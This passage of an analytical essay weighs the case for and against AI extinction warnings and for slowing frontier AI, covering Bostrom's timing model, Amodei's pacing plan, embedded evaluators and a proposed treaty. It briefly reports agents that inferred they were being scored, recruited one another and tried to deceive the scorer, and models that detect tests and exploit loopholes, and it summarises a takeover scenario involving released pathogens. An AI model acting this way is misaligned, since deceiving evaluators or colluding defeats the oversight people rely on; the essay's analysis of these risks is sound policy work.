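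Marcus wrote this two days after Coxon's resignation, and his criticism is narrower than the headline suggests. He disputes the warnings of extinction, above all of extinction by 2030. He defended Coxon against personal attacks and considered him a useful source on what people inside the companies believe. He thinks that AI is already doing harm, that the concentration of power in a few companies is highly dangerous, and that superintelligence will presumably arrive at some point. *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) endorses the neuroscientist Anil Seth's view that the July agents did "unexpectedly bad things", but rejects descriptions of them as a civilisation.

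People who fear extinction often answer with a comparison to chess. A beginner who plays a grandmaster can't predict the winning moves but can predict who will win. This is a good answer to anyone who demands every detail of the plan, but the prediction assumes both players start with equal pieces. An ordinary player with a queen and two rooks will usually beat a grandmaster who has only a king and a pawn. Marcus is in effect asking what pieces the AI would have, and superior intelligence doesn't determine that. Killing everyone is also much harder than winning.

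"AI 2027" does describe a route to catastrophe. Its AI releases a dozen pathogens that spread silently, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after people in bunkers and submarines. Whether or not the biology is plausible, the AI can do this only because people believed it was on their side and let it build its own factories, laboratories and drones. Most of the important events in the story therefore happen before anybody dies.

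Marcus's objection is therefore a strong reason to think extinction within a few years is less likely, but a much weaker reason to think the same of a permanent loss of control. People who survived but could never remove the AI would still have lost control of their future. Marcus could accept this without contradicting himself, since he takes concentrated power seriously, but it would weaken the reassurance he gave the television presenter Anderson Cooper.

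### Has anyone seen the things the argument needs?

The theory behind the warnings goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described the loop now called recursive self-improvement. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) counts "exactly zero instances" of this in the sixty years since. He also finds no instances of AI that understands its own strategic position, or of lethal misalignment that nobody can fix. He finished the paper on 30 November 2025, and a year of further evidence is now available.

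| What the theory requires | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sustained self-improvement | Progress at Anthropic has probably doubled in speed, largely because of AI. People still set the direction, and nobody knows whether the process can sustain itself. |
| Strategic awareness | Agents inferred that a scorer was judging them, recruited one another and tried to deceive it. They had no known aim beyond the test. |
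| Lethal misalignment that nobody can fix | None. OpenAI stopped its agents, and nobody died. |

El Louadi's "zero" is therefore out of date for the first two rows, though neither row shows everything the theory requires. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put more weight on the second. He wrote in *Import AI 471* (Clark, 2026) that the agents' communication and apparent selflessness were the scariest part of the attack, and that he had become much more worried about people losing a conflict with machines. On self-improvement, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, was alarmed by the warning in Anthropic's share filing about faster progress. Many risks that companies list in such filings never materialise, but METR's assessment gives this one some outside support.

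Sixty years without an intelligence explosion is also weaker evidence against Good's argument than it sounds. The argument applies only once machines can do the work of AI researchers, and for about 58 of those years they plainly could not. El Louadi's claim that no model had ever proposed a new type of architecture is more relevant. The TasteVal results are consistent with that claim, since none of the AI solutions checked there had a new component.

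Two of his graphs are weaker evidence than he thinks. One shows a smooth line of progress from 2012 to 2025, with no sudden acceleration. He calculated that line from the growth in computing power, using a formula for how performance rises with it, so it would have looked smooth however the models had actually performed.

The other graph shows research spending rising from $52 billion to $250 billion a year while annual gains on MLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains have to shrink as models approach that limit. Suppose, for illustration, that one model raises the score from 44% to 60.1%, which cuts errors from 56% to 39.9%, a 29% reduction. If a later model raises it from 88% to 91.6%, errors fall from 12% to 8.4%, a 30% reduction. The second gain is less than a quarter as large in points, but it removes a slightly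 larger share of the remaining errors.

### Could any evidence count against the warnings?

El Louadi also complains that nobody can test claims about superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor make this objection more carefully. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. The risk from the asteroid YR4 was speculative in this sense. Early in 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the question. Nuclear war is different, because no measurement can reveal whether it will happen in the next ten years.

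*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI risk is more like nuclear war than like the asteroid YR4. It probably has elements of both. Researchers can find out whether a particular way of training models makes them seek power, but whether a company under pressure will use a model it has doubts about depends on decisions that nobody has made yet. Calling a risk speculative in this sense is no reason to ignore it, since astronomers learned that YR4 was harmless by treating it as a possible threat.

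No one can test a prediction of extinction in advance, but many claims about the steps leading to it have dates. Cotra's forecast about rogue deployments, Amodei's about an internet takeover and the AI Futures Project's about a superhuman AI researcher can all be checked by the end of 2027. If nothing of the kind has happened by then, the forecasters should lose credibility.

The complaint has more force against Yudkowsky and Soares. They hold that an AI's good behaviour while it is weak is little evidence of what it will do once it is strong. This may be true, but it means that even a long run of well-behaved models could not prove their critics right. Almost nothing people could observe beforehand would count against the conclusion, short of reading the AI's goals directly from its internals.

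The normal technology thesis has some of the same trouble. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor told readers that a new breakthrough should not make them doubt the thesis, and admitted that many people find it nearly tautological. But they also made two predictions that others can check. They said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

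Recent results cast doubt on the forecasting prediction. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems, whereas the professionals had been far ahead in spring 2025. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests of this kind because people often give to charity willingly. Their objection is fair, but the results still leave a smaller range of human judgement in which AI has no advantage.

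### Are the warnings hype, or a distraction?

The last group of objections is about the people giving the warnings and the effects of what they say. Some critics think companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful. Others suspect them of seeking regulatory capture, or of using talk of extinction to distract the public from surveillance and lost jobs.

Alexander answers the charge of bad faith mainly with history. In October 2013, Amodei discussed the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity in a 62-page conversation with Yudkowsky and others. He did not work in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, while at OpenAI, Amodei hired an adviser who suggested that AI companies form a coalition and eventually work with an international body modelled on NATO. Alexander adds that researchers with no company to promote are just as worried,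 and that several people have given up shares worth millions to say so, while LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, is not worried.

This evidence of sincerity is hard to dismiss, at least for Amodei and the people who left, but it doesn't answer critics who never doubted that the fear was real. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that Silicon Valley has spent years promoting a myth of geniuses whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding, that it has come to believe the myth, and that journalists then treat engineers as authorities on the fate of humanity. Marcus also accepts that many insiders mean what they say, but thinks a decade of doom talk has made the leading companies richer, because investors hear "this could kill us all" and send more money. Sincere people can also ask for rules that happen to suit them. Whether a proposed rule does so depends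 on its effect on smaller competitors, not on what a founder believed in 2013.

The underlying events can be real even when the framing is bad. In *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, Shalizi and Farrell (2026) mock the enthusiasts who await "machine gods", but accept that agents have solved major open problems in mathematics and hacked other people's websites.

The charge that the warnings distract from AI's immediate harms is the easiest of these to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in all. Participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits, and then said how much various risks worried them. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less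 worried about immediate harms, which already worried them more.

That is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed capacity for worry. But the experiments tested a few headlines rather than years of coverage, and they measured public attitudes. El Louadi's complaint is mostly about governments and funders, who have limited time and money. A minister who can pass only one bill this year may well have to choose between auditing frontier models and regulating automated hiring, whatever voters think.

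Talk of superintelligence may also affect government policy in a way its critics did not expect. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, argues that such language distorts people's understanding of computer systems and derails regulation. Sinha reports that Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Trump was arguing for a race in the vocabulary of people who want AI companies to slow down.

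## Is it reasonable to act before the evidence is conclusive?

AI models improve within months, but evidence about their effects on society takes much longer to collect. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may commit itself to measures that do nothing or cause harm, while one that waits for proof may leave people unprotected against a serious danger.

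An early rule could fail because the way AI improves can change. A few years ago, AI companies made most of their progress by building larger models and training them on more data, so a government might sensibly have limited the size of that initial training. That rule would now miss much of the progress, which comes increasingly from later steps, such as refining a trained model or letting it use more computing power on each answer.

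But waiting may not produce good evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), accepts that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire. It still rules out waiting for conclusive evidence when the possible harm is severe. The plan leaves some other risks for later, because safeguards are much easier to design once people know how the dangerous capability will arise.

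### The value of keeping a choice open

A landowner who cuts down an ancient forest this year can't decide next year to keep it, but one who waits can still cut it down. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that this difference matters when better information is on its way. An irreversible choice removes the ability to use that information later. Economists call the value of that ability "option value", and it gives even someone who is comfortable with risk a reason to hesitate before doing something permanent.

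Suppose a company could build a powerful AI now. In this example, which uses invented numbers, there is a 90% chance that the AI is safe and brings a benefit of 100, and a 10% chance that it is dangerous and causes a loss of 1,000. Waiting causes a loss of 10 but gives researchers time to study the AI, and the company will not build it if the researchers find that it is dangerous.

| Choice | Calculation | Average result |
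|---|---|---|
| Never build | | 0 |
| Build now | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 | −10 |
| Wait, and catch half the dangerous cases | 0.9 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 − 10 | 30 |
| Wait, and catch none | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 − 10 | −20 |

Waiting is the best choice if the study catches half the dangerous cases, and the worst if it catches none. The study has to catch more than a fifth of them for waiting to do better than never building. If it caught half the dangerous cases but false alarms also led the company to abandon a third of the safe ones, the average result of waiting would fall from 30 to 0.

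The cost of 10 is like an insurance premium, because the company pays it even if the AI was safe all along. If the study detects half the dangerous cases, waiting is the best choice when the chance of danger is between 2% and 15%. Below that range the company does better to build now, and above it, never to build. So two people could agree to wait even if one puts the chance of danger at 3% and the other at 12%.

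This argument applies only to irreversible steps, such as releasing a model's weights or launching a system that nobody could later remove. A company can withdraw an ordinary chatbot, so the argument gives little reason to delay releasing one.

### What would people do with the time?

Amodei opposed a pause in 2023 but wants a slowdown now, and he bases both positions on what researchers could do with the extra time. He thinks they could have learned little from the models of 2023, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that if researchers had an extra year or two to advance alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

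In terms of the example, he thinks a pause in 2023 would have caught almost none of the dangerous cases and that one now might catch many. That seems broadly right about alignment research, but people can also use the time to prepare. *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, which introduces an analysis by the think tank Institute for Progress, mentions better security around biology laboratories as one possible use. Governments could have worked on that or trained inspectors in 2023, without any advanced models to study.

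If researchers learn most from the most capable models, as he argues, there will always be a case for building one more before slowing down. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous to study by building a model that has them.

### How many lives would a delay cost?

About 170,000 people die every day. Sufficiently advanced AI might prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing, so delaying it could also be deadly. Amodei feels this personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

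The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked out the trade-off in most detail. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and likens superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. A safe superintelligence would keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately therefore raises life expectancy if

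*(1 − chance that it kills everyone) × 1,400 > 40*

which holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure describes average lifespans and is a poor guide to what people should accept. Even with a 90% risk of everyone dying at once, average life expectancy would rise to 140 years. Bostrom also considers more realistic models, in which safety improves with time and extra years of life can count for less. These often favour moving quickly until the AI is nearly ready, then pausing briefly before putting it fully to use. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

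A rough calculation shows how much a delay must reduce extinction risk to prevent more deaths than it causes. Suppose advanced AI would end all deaths on the day it arrived, which is the assumption least favorable to delay. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so each percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to about 82 million expected deaths.

| Delay | Deaths during the delay | Cut in extinction risk that would save as many people |
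|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.4 million | 0.03 percentage points |
| 90 days | 15 million | 0.2 points |
| 1 year | 62 million | 0.75 points |
| 20 years | 1.2 billion | 15 points |

If the risk starts at 10% and each year of safety work removes 20% of the remaining risk, waiting is worthwhile for five years, after which the yearly improvement is too small to justify more delay. If each year removes 90% of it, waiting is worthwhile for two years, and if each year removes only 1% of it, waiting is never worthwhile. Bostrom finds the same pattern, with the longest delays when safety improves slowly but not too slowly.

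These sums count only people alive today. Bostrom chose this limit, and he cautions in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that deciding on the best timing overall would mean considering other things too. If future generations also count, extinction is a far greater loss, and Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays could then be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

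In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Häggström finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's model is less one-sided, because its result depends on how quickly safety work reduces the risk. Nobody has a good measurement of that rate, which affects the result more than the exact number of deaths per day does.

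### Caution has dangers of its own

Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, governments should forbid an activity until someone shows that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this gives no guidance, because a ban often creates dangers that the principle would also forbid. Germany, for example, decided to close its nuclear power stations after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and coal replaced much of their electricity. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the change caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly through air pollution.

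Sunstein accepted a limited form of precaution. He thought governments should take special care to avoid catastrophes whose probability they can't estimate, provided they also count the costs and risks of the precautions.

Slowing AI down risks letting a less careful rival build it first. In the earlier example, suppose a rival launches an AI during the delay, and that this AI has a 20% chance of being dangerous. The average result is then 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10 = −130. If the chance of a rival launching during the delay is above 25%, waiting is worse than building now, even though the study would have caught half the dangerous cases. This assumes that building first would stop the rival. If the rival would launch anyway, hurrying achieves much less.

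A leader therefore loses fairly little by waiting until its lead runs out, but may lose a lot by waiting longer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

Some people think the leading companies should stop anyway, a proposal known as SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Scott Alexander argued against it this autumn. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, argued against Alexander. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supports SURA on moral grounds, arguing that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever competitors do.

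That argument is persuasive if stopping would cause a delay. A company that stopped might just lose its influence, but giving up enormous sums of money could also convince governments in a way that essays by chief executives have not. I don't know of good evidence about which effect would be larger, and probably nobody has any.

Controls can also outlast the reasons for them. Britain brought back income tax in 1842 as a temporary measure, and Parliament has kept renewing it ever since. An agency set up to slow AI would have staff and a budget to defend, and established companies might come to like rules that kept out newcomers. A system for inspecting computers could be worse, because a future government might use it against its opponents. Expiry dates make it easier to abandon a mistaken policy, but legislators can keep renewing it, as they have with the income tax.

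### Amodei's plan to slow down

The plan that Amodei published in September has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. They would need government help, because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult.
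3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

The steps need not happen in this order, and none requires companies to stop training models. Dean Ball, who signed the employees' letter on pacing, said in a discussion reproduced in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that he and most of the signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown, to a pace still much faster than today's. A slowdown of that kind would do little harm if the danger proves small, but it may not be enough if the danger is large.

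Amodei (2026) added more detail on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. According to Parekh, Amodei's proposed law would require frontier companies to assess the risks whenever they began training a model or using it internally. The government or licensed testers could block training as well as release. Companies would also have to admit embedded evaluators, and they could not train or deploy models above certain capability levels without matching safety improvements.

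Under the newest proposal, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, a company that trains a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve later ones. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, except for safety and security work. It has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, and begun moving over 100 additional technical staff to safety and security. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic could abandon them.

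Häggström thinks 14 days is absurdly short. He calculates that even if six more generations of Claude separated us from the point of no return, the waits would total only 84 days. On the same assumption, the proposed legal wait would add 12 to 18 months, which is close to the year or two that Amodei says could make a great difference. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because a company could continue its research with the previous model.

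According to Parekh, Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, so a series of legal waits lasting 12 to 18 months could use up the whole lead unless China also slowed down or the lead grew. This may explain why Amodei combines his plan with tighter export controls, though Chinese officials may find it harder to cooperate with a country that is trying to hold them back. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, suggests that it may still be good to start with domestic regulation. That seems reasonable for the first few months of delay, which have the smallest downsides.

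If the danger proved small, the plan would probably be a tolerable mistake. On the harsh assumptions of the earlier table, a total delay of 18 months would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 1.1 percentage points to save as many lives as were lost to the delay. Someone who puts that risk at 10% could easily believe it would, but a cut that large is impossible if the risk is only 0.5% to begin with. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading after the announcement, so investors did not seem to expect a heavy cost to the company. However, its own 14-day wait is much weaker than the law Amodei wants.

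Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition could make AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is currently winning the race. A slowdown that preserves everyone's position benefits the leader most, so it would not have favored Anthropic in 2023 as it does now. This is a good reason for someone other than Amodei to set the limits, but it is not evidence that the limits are unnecessary.

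Mowshowitz (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026) considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", but agrees with two parts of the proposal that would make a poor federal law less damaging. States could still pass stricter rules, and a company that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. These provisions partly answer the worry that an early law would entrench ineffective measures.

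### Evaluators inside the companies

The first of Amodei's three steps has begun. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR would get employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment, workspace in Anthropic's offices and access to its internal tools. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to leave out certain sensitive information. SecureBio and Accenture also evaluate the company's work, with less access.

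Anthropic also says it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Companies could keep that pledge while giving them much less than employee-like access. Amodei wants governments to require other frontier companies to match what Anthropic has done.

The comparison with banks makes Anthropic's arrangement look stronger than it is. A bank can't dismiss its examiners because it dislikes their findings, and the regulator can order it to change. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few people for the job and too little independence, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees.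 Gyges notes that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. These rules are sensible, but friendships can also make people reluctant to criticise. Redaction also limits outside evaluators, as it did in METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

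Even so, I think this is the easiest of the proposals to defend, because the companies would lose so little if the danger proved small. They would have provided some desks and a good deal of staff time, and accepted some risk of leaks. They might also have caught ordinary security failures. For instance, an outsider with permission to publish might have made it harder for OpenAI to let its hacking test continue in June. The greater worry is that the danger is large and people relax because six evaluators are in the building. A law that gave evaluators a right of access, and let someone act on what they found, would reduce that worry considerably.

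Whoever makes the final decision also has to understand the evidence. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that time pressure and AI-written documents have weakened the link between a good safety report and real understanding. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. Decision-makers would also record what they do not understand and whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues have tried the method on paper, including for a fictional robot manufacturer that wanted an AI agent to write its code, but have not yet tested real executives. The method would take some valuable time, but little would be lost even if AI turns out to be quite safe.

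### A treaty against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think slowing down is not enough. They propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would stop progress towards superintelligence until people could develop it safely, which might take decades. People could keep using existing AI.

The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is a hundredth of the size at which California's law begins to apply. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, used about four times that limit. Better methods can make models more capable without larger runs, so the treaty would also restrict some research. Inspectors would use interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance.

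Enforcing the treaty would depend mainly on controlling chips. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions, and treaty members would disrupt dangerous projects if necessary.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the treaty the world would lose useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also admit that the treaty would open some routes to authoritarian rule, though they think the present course opens more. They consider the treaty worth these drawbacks because even a 10% chance of extinction is far above the risk people accept elsewhere, for instance from nuclear power.

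If the danger proved small, the full treaty would be by far the most harmful mistake. By the earlier calculation, a 20-year halt would have to cut the risk of extinction by 15 percentage points to save as many people alive today as would die because of the delay. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could not justify the treaty on that basis even if it removed the risk entirely. The table overstates the deaths from delay, because current AI could still help medical research and superintelligence would not end all deaths overnight. Counting future generations would also strengthen the case for the treaty. But among people who care mostly about those now alive, the full treaty should appeal mainly to those who think disaster is likely.

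The agreement's enforcement system is easier to defend than the halt itself. A halt could be enforced now because advanced chips are expensive, few companies can make them, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them. Scher and colleagues warn that this may change as chips spread and AI improves, so a government that waits for conclusive evidence might no longer be able to enforce a halt. They suggest building up to the full agreement in stages.

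Governments could start by recording where large groups of chips are and testing ways to verify how their owners use them, without limiting anyone's training. The records would be the part of this plan most open to abuse, so governments would have to restrict who could see them and what officials could do with them. If AI proved safe, governments would have paid only for a register and some inspectors, and they could still halt training if the evidence got worse.
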